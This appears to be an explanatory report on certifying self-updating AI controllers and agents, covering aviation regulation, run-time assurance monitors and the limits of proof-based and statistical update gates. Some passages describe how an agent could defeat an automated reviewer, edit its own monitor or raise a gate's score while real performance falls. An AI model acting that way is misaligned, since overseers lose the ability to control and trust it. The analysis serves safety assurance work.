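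The FAA also holds the designer responsible for what an AI system does, unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else. The designer of a learning system would therefore be responsible for behaviour that first appeared after delivery, and would want some bound on it even if the regulator didn't require one.

### What EASA has proposed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also excludes online learning, meaning learning that continues in operation, from its concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. The paper isn't binding, but it gives companies an early view of what EASA is likely to expect.

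EASA sorts applications into levels by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. Level 2 systems can select and carry out actions while a person supervises and can override them. Level 3 systems have full authority, and a person either monitors them remotely or is not involved. Issue 02 covers only the first two levels.

EASA also limits how critical the function can be. Aviation software has assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA said it would initially accept no AI component containing level A or B items, even if the model was frozen and trained on labelled examples. For models trained on unlabelled data, the highest level it would accept is D. A developer with a learning flight controller would therefore face two obstacles in Europe, and a proof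 about how the controller learns would remove at most one.

EASA began turning this guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 and leaves other techniques for later. EASA's terms of reference base the rulemaking on Issue 02, which was written for frozen models.

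EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment in June 2026. The draft adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A developer can use reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze the model before it flies, so accepting this technique doesn't mean accepting learning in flight. EASA's announcement of the draft doesn't mention online learning.

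A second proposal is supposed to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that, as of 10 September, EASA had not yet issued it and had still to respond to comments on the first proposal, whose comment period closed in March.

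### The X-15 accident

Flight controllers that adapt in the air are much older than modern AI, and one of them played a part in a fatal accident. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had little effect in thin air and a strong effect in dense air, so a controller suited to one would be wrong for the other. Engineers installed an adaptive system, Honeywell's MH-96, on the third X-15 to handle both.

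The MH-96 adjusted its own gain, which is how strongly a controller moves the control surfaces in response to a given error. It raised the gain until a small oscillation began, then lowered it. Engineers no longer had to work out a suitable gain for every speed and altitude in advance. The aircraft made 64 flights with the system before the accident.

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the aircraft's controls. The pilot, Michael Adams, reached 266,000 feet (81 km) with the aircraft drifting off its heading. It then entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at around 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but still high enough to recover. However, the MH-96 had begun to oscillate and did not reduce its gain as the air thickened. The pitching grew until the loads exceeded 15 g, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

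The accident board blamed the loss of heading on distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, and found that the electrical disturbance had added to the pilot's workload. The adaptive system therefore didn't start the accident, but it failed when Adams most needed it, in conditions the earlier flights had not covered. By the rule of three, 64 flights without a loss could have shown only that the loss rate was below about 5 per cent.

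The MH-96's designers could not prove mathematically that the system would remain stable, because the necessary theory did not yet exist. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky revisited the accident in 2010 and simulated the aircraft with both the original system and a modern adaptive controller designed with a stability proof. The simulated aircraft lost control with the original system but not with the modern one. This result is encouraging for proofs, although the researchers knew in advance which failure the controller had to handle.

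### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA later tested adaptive neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. In 1999 the aircraft flew with networks that engineers had trained beforehand, which the FAA would now call learned AI. In the following decade, NASA flew a version that adapted in the air, intended to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. The controller modeled how the aircraft should respond to the pilot, and the networks adjusted their weights to reduce the difference between that response and the actual one.

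The engineers simulated damage during flight. In one test they froze a stabilator, one of the moving tail surfaces that control pitch and help with roll. Pilots then flew in formation, a task that demands precise control, both with the adaptation on and with it off. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the response in pitch. It also produced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and make the swings worse.

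A later, less favourable NASA report on improvements to the controller found that the earlier flights had shown potential when the simulated damage made the aircraft less stable, but little or no benefit when a control surface failed. NASA had limited the commands the networks could give and kept a conventional control system to fall back on. The flights showed that a network could adapt safely on a crewed aircraft with these safeguards, but not that adaptation reliably helped. The trouble in roll involved the pilot, who would be left out of a stability proof covering only the aircraft and controller.

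### How run-time assurance works

The F-15's protection was a form of run-time assurance, which has four parts:

- The untrusted controller does the useful work. It may be a neural network, a language-model agent or ordinary software too complicated to verify.
- The monitor measures the state of the system, such as its position and speed, at regular intervals.
- The switching condition is the rule by which the monitor decides whether the untrusted controller may keep control until the next check.
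- The backup is a simple controller that engineers have verified. It takes over when the condition fails and brings the system to a safe state.

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a well-known form of run-time assurance, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. They wanted to let engineers replace control software while the system it controlled was running, without risking an accident if the new software was faulty. In 2017 the standards body ASTM published a practice for using run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft, which it later extended to other aircraft.

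The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that remains true at every step. Here the invariant is that the system is always in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup could take over and reach safety without an accident on the way. To preserve it, the monitor may leave the untrusted controller in charge only if every state that could arise before the next check is also recoverable.

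### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is d metres from a wall and driving towards it at v metres per second. The backup only brakes, at b = 5 m/s². The vehicle can accelerate at no more than a = 2 m/s², and the monitor checks every T = 0.5 seconds. For simplicity, assume the brakes act immediately.

A vehicle moving at speed v needs v²/2b metres to stop. At 20 m/s that is 400/10 = 40 metres. A monitor that waited until the wall was 40 metres away would sometimes be too late, because the vehicle keeps moving between checks and may speed up. In the worst case, the untrusted controller accelerates as hard as it can for the whole half second. The vehicle then covers vT + ½aT² metres and ends up at speed v + aT, so the monitor should let the controller continue only if

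d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b

At 20 m/s the right side is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres.

Suppose the wall is 60 metres away. The condition holds, so the untrusted controller keeps control. In the worst case, it accelerates fully, and half a second later the vehicle is 49.75 metres from the wall at 21 m/s. Accelerating for another half second and then braking to a stop would take 59.15 metres, so the monitor switches to the backup, which stops the vehicle in 44.1 metres, 5.65 metres short of the wall.

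At every check, if the condition holds, the vehicle will still be able to stop at the next check, even in the worst case. If the condition fails, the backup brakes the vehicle, which can still stop because the condition held at the previous check. A vehicle that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one.

### Why the controller can change freely

The inequality contains the vehicle's speed, its distance from the wall, its brakes, its maximum acceleration and the time between checks. How the untrusted controller chooses its commands doesn't matter, because the proof allows for the worst command the vehicle can carry out. An agent acting as that controller could retrain its weights, rewrite its prompts or replace its entire program between checks, and the vehicle would still stop before the wall.

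Small changes can't add up to a large loss of safety here either, because the same fixed limit applies to every version, however many changes came before it. Those changes don't have to be checked at a gate to preserve this one property.

The guarantee no longer holds if the parts that the proof relies on change. Suppose a stronger engine doubles the maximum acceleration to 4 m/s², but the monitor stays the same. At 55 metres and 20 m/s, the old condition still lets the controller continue. Half a second later the vehicle is 44.5 metres from the wall at 22 m/s and needs 48.4 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 6 m/s. Giving a software agent new permissions is like fitting a stronger engine. The agent must also be unable to edit the monitor, the backup or the switch between them.

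The guarantee also covers safety only as the condition defines it. An update might make the controller so erratic that the backup stops the vehicle every few minutes. The vehicle would never hit the wall, but it would be impractical to use. The owner still has to test whether each version does its job, though this takes much less testing than showing that a catastrophic failure is extremely rare.

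In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) accepted similar reasoning about AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. Run-time assurance applies the idea to a moving system, where the check has to finish before the next action.

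### What can break the guarantee

The monitor protects only against the hazards its designers thought of, and a proof can't show that their list is complete. The braking rule accounts for the wall but not for a lorry following close behind, so a sudden stop could cause the accident the backup was meant to prevent. Adding the lorry to the model makes the proof harder, and some combinations of speed and distance may leave no safe action.

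Sensor errors can make a correct rule fail. Suppose the vehicle is 50 metres from the wall but the sensor reads 55. The monitor lets the controller continue, and after half a second of full acceleration the vehicle is 39.75 metres away and needs 44.1 metres to stop. If the designers know that the sensor is never wrong by more than 5 metres, they can add 5 metres to the required distance. This restores the proof, but the vehicle will stop earlier than necessary most of the time. If they can't bound the error, no fixed margin is enough. They also need a bound on how weak the brakes can be, since braking on a wet road might be only 4 m/s² instead of 5.

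Some systems also have no safe state to fall back on. A car can stop and stay stopped, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. After a backup pulls an aircraft out of a dive, a pilot or another verified controller still has to fly it safely. No backup can save an aircraft that is already too low or too slow to recover, so the monitor has to act before then.

In 2024 the FAA listed run-time assurance as a research topic and raised questions about these weaknesses. It asked whether the evaluation model is right, how confident anyone can be that the secondary system guarantees safe performance, and why that system should serve only as a backup if it can guarantee safety. The last question is easy to answer in the braking example, because a vehicle that only brakes can't reach its destination. It is harder when the backup can do most of the job, because an operator would then have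 to explain what the untrusted controller adds.

A regulator could in principle certify the monitor and the backup and leave a controller that learns in flight uncertified, because the argument for doing so doesn't depend on what the controller contains. The FAA's roadmap raises this possibility only for learned AI, which doesn't change in flight.

### Run-time assurance in the air

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System protects pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented and fly towards the ground. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up. When that path comes too close to the terrain, the system performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

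Here the untrusted controller is a human pilot, and the system needs no model of how any particular pilot thinks. Its designers ranked their requirements in an unusual order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that interrupted them unnecessarily, so it waits until almost the last moment at which a recovery will work.

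In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. The automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft up, and the pilot recovered. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s. These recoveries from real emergencies are better evidence than a simulation, but they don't provide a measured failure rate. The system can't detect a tower missing from its terrain map, and an aircraft without enough speed may be unable to perform the recovery.

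The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, has flown with controllers closer to the ones regulators worry about. AI agents trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any time. The aircraft can also automatically disconnect an experimental controller that exceeds set limits, returning control to the pilots and the original flight software.

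DARPA reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. The team could not have worked at that pace if every revision had needed full certification. But 21 flights are too few to reveal much about rare failures, and the fallback depended partly on two expert pilots. The team made its changes between flights, so in the FAA's terms this was learned AI with very frequent updates. It operated under rules for experimental aircraft.

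### Tasks with a safe fallback outside flight

Whether the design would work for other agents depends mainly on what happens when the agent stops. Many office tasks can be interrupted more safely than flying because the work can wait, but others are harder to interrupt than they look.

| Agent's task | Possible fallback | When the fallback does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moving goods in a warehouse | Stop the robot | It blocks an emergency exit |
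| Sending payments | Hold the payment for a person | Wages or a debt fall due that day |
| Updating software | Restore the last approved version | The update has already deleted data |
| Trading shares | Place no more orders | Existing holdings keep losing value |
| Adjusting insulin | Keep the clinician's last dose | The patient's needs have changed |

Payments come closest to the braking example. Suppose a company allows its agent to send £50,000 a day without a signature. If the agent has sent S pounds so far that day and requests a transfer of x, the monitor permits it only if S + x ≤ 50,000, and otherwise holds it for a person to review. With £47,000 already sent, a request for £6,000 is held. The agent can't get around the limit by splitting a large transfer into small ones, and changing its prompts or weights doesn't affect the arithmetic. The agent could still send £50,000 to a fraudster,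 because the rule restricts only the amount.

Insulin is harder because a monitor can't simply cut off the supply. A patient with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin will become dangerously ill. The last approved dose is a better fallback, but it becomes less safe as the patient's condition changes, so somebody has to review it within a known time.

No fallback can undo a disclosure once an outsider has read a confidential record, so the monitor has to act before the message leaves. It has to detect confidential material in any wording, which it cannot measure the way it can measure the distance to a wall. A second language model could judge each message, but the guarantee would then depend on a component that nobody has verified. A company can get a firmer guarantee by limiting the agent to a list of approved recipients, which simple software can check exactly, but some legitimate messages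 will then have to wait for a person.

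## Agents that must prove each rewrite is an improvement

Run-time assurance leaves the controller unproved and relies on proofs about the equipment around it. An older idea requires the agent to prove that each rewrite is an improvement before making it. Most of this work is theoretical, but it shows that no fully automatic proof-based gate can accept every improvement and reject every other change. A gate can still be sound, meaning that it never accepts a bad change, if its owner is willing to lose some good ones.

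### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose theorems limit what it can prove.

The program has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for worthwhile rewrites. It reasons from axioms, statements that it takes as true without proof, which describe:

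- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the machine's own initial code;
- the environment, or at least a set of probability distributions that includes the real one;
- the rewards the machine can receive and the costs of its actions, including time spent computing;
- the utility function, which is the quantity to maximise, typically the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life.

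The searcher also has the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability. It runs small programs that build proofs line by line, and the instructions available to them allow only axioms, valid inferences and recorded observations of the machine's own memory. An invalid proof therefore can't arise. The search ends when a proof reaches a "target theorem", which has the form

u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(keep running the current code at time t)

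where u is the utility function. The machine then runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

A proof only has to establish which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without knowing how much it will help.

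### One proof for all later rewrites

Schmidhuber argues that the target theorem accounts for the risk that a harmless-looking rewrite could lead to a destructive one later. Utility includes all reward until the end of the machine's life, so the value of switching depends on everything the new code will go on to do, including its own later rewrites. Suppose the current code earns 8 units of reward a day for the next 100 days. New code would earn 10 a day, but on day 50 it would make a further change that shuts the machine down. Switching is worth 500 and staying is worth 800, so the target theorem is false and a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

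The other side of the inequality is the value of keeping the current code, which includes any better rewrite the machine would find later by continuing to search. A proved rewrite is therefore better than waiting for an alternative. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better as measured by the old one.

This deals with many small updates adding up to a large loss, at least as the utility function measures loss, but it doesn't limit how far behaviour can change. Schmidhuber points out that in some environments the machine would do best to delete most of its software and repeat one rewarding action for ever. Because the usual utility function is an expected value, the machine may also accept a small chance of disaster for frequent small gains. An approver would need the approved limits written into the target theorem as a separate condition, or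 a utility function whose penalty for breaking them outweighs the gains.

### Why the proofs are hard to obtain

Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore has to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber wasn't troubled by this, since people can't prove that those changes are improvements either.

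Search time is a more practical obstacle. The initial searcher gives each proof-building program a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. In a language with 50 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets one part in 50²⁰, so finding the right program could take about 10³⁴ times as long as running it. Schmidhuber proved that this search is optimal in a sense that ignores constant factors, however large. The machine could in principle speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to use the existing one to find a proof that the change is an improvement.

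Amin (2026) argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that large language models are making it practical to generate program changes together with their proofs, which a small trusted program can then check.

For a learning system, though, it is often unclear what anyone could prove. Whether retraining a model on last month's patients will help next month's depends on who next month's patients are, so a proof would need axioms that describe them. Schmidhuber replied that the axioms can include probability theory, and that researchers regularly prove results about learning under uncertainty. They do, but those results depend on assumptions about where the data come from, and a hospital that can't justify the assumptions gains little from the proof.

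Developers of self-improving agents have mostly used measurements instead of proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues approximate the Gödel machine with coding agents that edit their own code. They found a mismatch between an agent's score on a coding benchmark and its potential for further self-improvement. Accepting rewrites based only on the current score therefore loses the Gödel machine's main advantage, that each proof takes later rewrites into account. Statistical Gödel Machines, a more recent variant, replace the proof with a statistical guarantee.

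### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even with perfect axioms and unlimited time, an agent that reasons about its successors faces a logical problem. It usually can't list everything a successor will do, particularly if the successor is more capable. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, compares this with the position of Deep Blue's makers, who couldn't predict the chess computer's exact moves but understood how it searched for them and could justifiably believe it was trying to win. A self-modifying agent needs a similarly general argument about its successor.

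Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why such an argument is hard to make in formal logic. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) restates the problem with a simple agent. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests alternatives, each with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The proofs use some formal system T, such as the standard axioms of set theory. The agent takes a suggested action if its proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default.

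A person can easily see why this is safe. If everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse than its default. Now suppose the agent wants to replace itself with a successor of the same design. It must reproduce the person's argument inside T: the successor acts only on what T proves, and what T proves is true, so the successor's actions are good. For this, T has to prove the following for every relevant statement φ:

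If T proves φ, then φ is true.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that T can prove this only for statements φ that it already proves outright. The argument is short:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Add "φ is false" to T as an extra axiom.
2. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove φ.
3. That amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, because if "φ is false" led to a contradiction, T would prove φ.
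4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.
5. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so "φ is false" does lead to a contradiction and T proves φ.

If T could prove that whatever it proves is true, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and an agent using it could justify any action. Without such a proof, the agent can't approve some obviously safe rewrites, even ones that keep the same design and proof system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

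The Gödel machine has the same difficulty. Its target theorem must account for later rewrites, which the machine will accept based on proofs from its own axioms. Fallenstein and Soares note that this makes it very difficult for such an agent to prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber's guarantee still holds for any rewrite the machine accepts, but it may accept very few.

The obstacle also prevents a serious mistake. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed at some point and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent using standard set theory can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button instead. They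 add that one attempt to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same paradox.

### Partial solutions

The simplest solution, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed, uses a sequence of proof systems. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't use this argument again. Starting with a higher system allows more rewrites, but the number is still fixed, and each successor has a weaker proof system than its predecessor.

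Fallenstein and Soares describe a more useful result for statements of the form "at every time step, this check passes", where a program can carry out the check. Their example is "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". For such statements, there is an infinite series of systems, each of which can prove the next one reliable, so an agent can justify any number of rewrites. The result doesn't cover a promise that somebody will eventually press the button, because that promise doesn't have this form.

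Many approved limits have this form. "The agent never sends more than £10,000 without a signature" is a condition that a program can check at every step. The agent still needs a model of its environment that a program could use to calculate what will happen, which is reasonable to expect when the environment is payment software but not when it is a patient.

A regulated agent can avoid most of this difficulty if people keep the proof checker outside its control. They can then decide once that they trust T, and no version of the agent has to prove anything about how its successor reasons. The agent can't improve the checker, but an approver would probably want that restriction anyway. Research on trust in successors addressed a harder case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced further work by Fallenstein and Soares, described agents that might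 far surpass human intelligence by improving themselves. Such an agent might also want to redesign its proof checker.

### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

Even a fixed gate that isn't restricted to checking proofs has limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether an automatic gate could get every decision right. The ideal gate would be sound and complete, where complete means that it accepts every real improvement, and it would always reach a decision.

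Moser and colleagues proved that no such gate exists, using a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. An update is an improvement if it raises the score. Let p be a current program that outputs 0, so it scores 0, and let V be any gate that always reaches a decision. The proposed replacement, q, does the following:

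1. It runs V to find out whether V would accept q as a replacement for p.
2. If V would accept, it outputs 0.
3. If V would reject, it outputs 1.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, a program can refer to its own code in this way. V must either accept or reject q. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so V isn't sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is a real improvement, so V isn't complete.

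The result is closely related to Rice's theorem (1953), by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. So no gate can accept every change that keeps an agent within approved limits and reject all others, and the same is true of improvements. The proof by Moser and colleagues also constructs the update that defeats the gate. Their example is contrived, but an agent that can predict how an automated reviewer will respond has the main ability it needs to exploit that reviewer.

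They also ruled out several workarounds. One is to require the gate only to find one improvement in a list of proposals, instead of judging each proposal correctly. This fails because the list can contain a program that is good only if the gate doesn't choose it, followed by copies of the current program. Another is to let the gate make random choices and be wrong at most a third of the time. This fails because a slower program could try every possible sequence of choices and take the majority verdict. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which can't exist.

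Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an agent to construct a bad update, but the bad update still exists, and the agent may learn to predict the gate's decisions from earlier ones. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a computer program, but this doesn't show that a human reviewer would be reliable.

### What a time limit restores

The proof depends on programs having no time limit. Moser and colleagues showed that a gate can be sound and complete if it evaluates only what each program does within a fixed time and considers a finite list of proposals, because it can then run them all. With a limit of one hour per program and 20 proposals, testing the current program and all the candidates takes at most 21 hours, plus a limited time to generate each proposal.

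The trick with q no longer works. To compute the gate's decision, q has to run the gate. That takes longer than an hour, so q misses the deadline and scores 0.

The conditions are stricter for agents that interact with the world. The gate requires finitely many possible actions and observations, exact probabilities for how the environment responds, and a cap on the agent's computation at each step. A software simulator can meet these conditions but a hospital ward can't, so the guarantee for a gate tested in simulation applies only to the simulator.

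The guarantee also covers only the time-limited score, which can rise at every update while true performance falls. Moser and colleagues constructed an example of this in which neither the agent nor anyone else is trying to deceive the gate. The agent starts out solving all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to meet the time limit. Each update makes it fast on one task and makes it give up on another.

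| Version | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate's decisions to accept all five updates are correct by its own measure, but the agent ends up solving half as many tasks. Comparing each version with the original wouldn't help, because version 5 also beats version 0 within the limit. A fixed reference version protects against accumulated losses only if the test can detect them. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast an agent could lose performance if it adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

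Something similar happens in practice. Pu and colleagues cite work on self-improving systems in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness, measured by an outside test, fell.

### Sound gates that reject good changes

The impossibility theorem rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete, so it does not show that regulators can never rely on an automatic gate. A gate can be sound by rejecting every rewrite, or complete by accepting every one. An approver mainly needs soundness, since a rejected improvement leaves the approved version in use. Incompleteness mostly hurts the developer, although patients or customers may also lose if the gate blocks a valuable repair.

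The useful kind of sound gate accepts a change only when it comes with a proof that a trusted checker can verify. Moser and colleagues note that the Gödel machine belongs to this family, and they show that with their simple score such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. Given unlimited time, a program could list every change the gate would ever accept by working through all possible proofs. No program can list every real improvement, because it would have to confirm that the old program never outputs 1, and when a program runs forever there may be no sign that it will. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, someone could add them to the first program's list by hand, and that program would then list every real improvement, which is impossible.

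This gives little indication of how many useful changes a developer would lose. The missed improvements might be strange programs that nobody would propose, or they might include most retrained neural networks. The loss depends on which property the gate protects and how easy that property is to prove.

Amin has built a working gate of this kind for a system whose programs can change the rules for running them. Each change must come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof must show that the change is a "conservative extension", which broadly means that it adds new behaviour without altering what already worked. One accepted change gave a meaning to expressions that start with a number, so that (2 3 4) now gives 24, the product of the numbers, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

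After any number of accepted changes, the system is still a conservative extension of the original, so an approver could keep relying on everything the original did correctly. But a conservative extension also preserves the original's mistakes, so this gate would block many bug fixes. New behaviour may also be harmful, and a developer would need a further condition to exclude it. Amin's design allows changes to the gate itself if they pass another gate one level up.

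Some restricted kinds of program allow a gate to be both sound and complete. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of programs that take a list of yes-or-no inputs and report whether an odd number of chosen inputs are "yes". Two such programs behave identically if and only if they use the same chosen inputs. A checker can therefore compare the two lists of chosen inputs almost instantly, whereas testing every case with 40 inputs would take about a trillion runs. The more freely an agent can rewrite itself, the less likely such a shortcut is to exist.

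### What a fixed envelope guarantees

Lu's paper also contains a proposition about agents that modify themselves inside a fixed "envelope". The envelope has three parts that stay the same for every version: an admission rule that determines which versions may run, an exposure rule that determines what information and records they may use, and a checker that accepts or rejects their answers. All versions share the same limits on code size, history size and running time. The proposition also assumes that every admitted version is sound for the same specification, so any answer the checker accepts is correct.

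Under these conditions, every answer the checker accepts is correct, whichever admitted version produced it and whatever changes came before. An agent can therefore change how it looks for answers without weakening the guarantee on accepted answers. Lu also proves that checking the whole family of versions is in the same complexity class as checking a single version.

The correctness part follows almost immediately from the assumption that every admitted version is sound. Lu says that somebody has to establish this assumption separately, and that checking the form of a new version's code isn't enough. One proof about the checker covers all versions if it examines each answer the same way whatever version produced it, but if a new version can affect how the checker works, each version needs its own proof.

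A small experiment by Lu shows how a limit on an agent can still hold after the agent improves greatly. The agent repairs tiny programs that combine inputs of 1 or 0. With four inputs, the program combines the first pair, then the second pair, and then the two results. Under the original permissions, the agent may choose AND, OR or XOR for each pair, but the final operation must be AND. AND gives 1 if both values are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. If the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 0, the second pair gives 0 whichever operation the agent picks, so the final AND also gives 0. No permitted rewrite can make the program output 1 on these inputs, however much the agent improves.

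Lu then compared two search methods with the same permissions. In a version with eight inputs and every operation open to change, trying programs in a fixed order took an average of 1,094 calls to the checker, while a method that learned from each failed attempt took about 10. Both could find the same 2,187 programs. The agent was a simple search procedure, not a language model, but the proof about the limit didn't depend on how the agent searched.

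Changing the agent's permissions, however, can change what it is able to output. Once Lu allowed the agent to replace the final AND with OR, it could output 1 on the inputs above. According to Lu, an update to the search method keeps the existing guarantee, a wider permission needs a new argument about what the agent can now do, and a new checker needs its own proof of soundness. A regulator could use these distinctions to decide which updates to allow without review.

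The scheme resembles an FDA change plan, except that an FDA protocol usually tests a sample of cases, while Lu's checker must be right about every answer it accepts. This is feasible when software can verify the answer, as with an insulin dose that must follow a clinician's written rule. No known checker can do this for a diagnosis from a scan, where even experts may disagree about the right answer. In such cases, a developer can still freeze permissions and limit what may change, but will need statistical evidence that accepted answers are correct.

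## Statistical certificates for an agent's updates

When an agent's usefulness depends on next month's patients or customers, a developer can rarely prove that an update is an improvement. Test results can support a weaker certificate, which limits the probability of accepting a bad update. This probability is hard to limit over repeated updates, because a gate that accepts 5 per cent of bad updates will almost certainly accept at least one out of a hundred.

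### One update, judged on old data

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method for making one such decision. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The user sets a minimum level of performance and an error probability δ, and the probability that the method returns a policy that performs below that minimum is at most δ. The method uses data the existing policy has already produced, so nobody has to try the new policy on real cases first.

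A common way to do this is importance sampling, which gives more weight to past cases in which the old policy acted as the new one would. Suppose that over 100 days an old policy randomly gave a low dose of a drug on 80 days and a high dose on 20. The patient had a bad reaction on four of the low-dose days and two of the high-dose days, or 6 per cent of days overall. A new policy would give the high dose 60 per cent of the time instead of 20, and the low dose 40 per cent instead of 80. Each high-dose day therefore counts three times and each low-dose day counts half, so the estimated rate of bad reactions under the new policy is

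(2 × 3 + 4 × 0.5) / 100 = 8 per cent

Most of that estimate comes from two bad days, so it is very uncertain. If the old policy had never given the high dose, the data would contain no information about that dose. An agent that adds a new tool has the same problem, because there are no old records of it using the tool.

To allow for the uncertainty, the method compares a confidence limit with the requirement instead of the estimate itself. If n independent scores lie between 0 and 1 and have average m, Hoeffding's inequality gives this lower limit for the true average, with probability at least 1 − δ:

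m − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose the minimum is 0.80, the new policy's average is 0.85 and δ is 0.05. With 200 scores the lower limit is 0.76 and the policy fails, but with 1,000 scores the limit rises to 0.81 and the policy passes. Importance sampling usually needs more data than this, because a score that counts three times can be as high as 3.

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to other kinds of machine learning and other kinds of harm. They called their algorithms "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable. If a(D) is the solution that algorithm a produces from data D, the algorithm must satisfy

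Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. It then runs the test on the other part, because the candidate would tend to look good on the data used to choose it. If the confidence limit meets the requirement, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and an institution can keep using the version it already approved.

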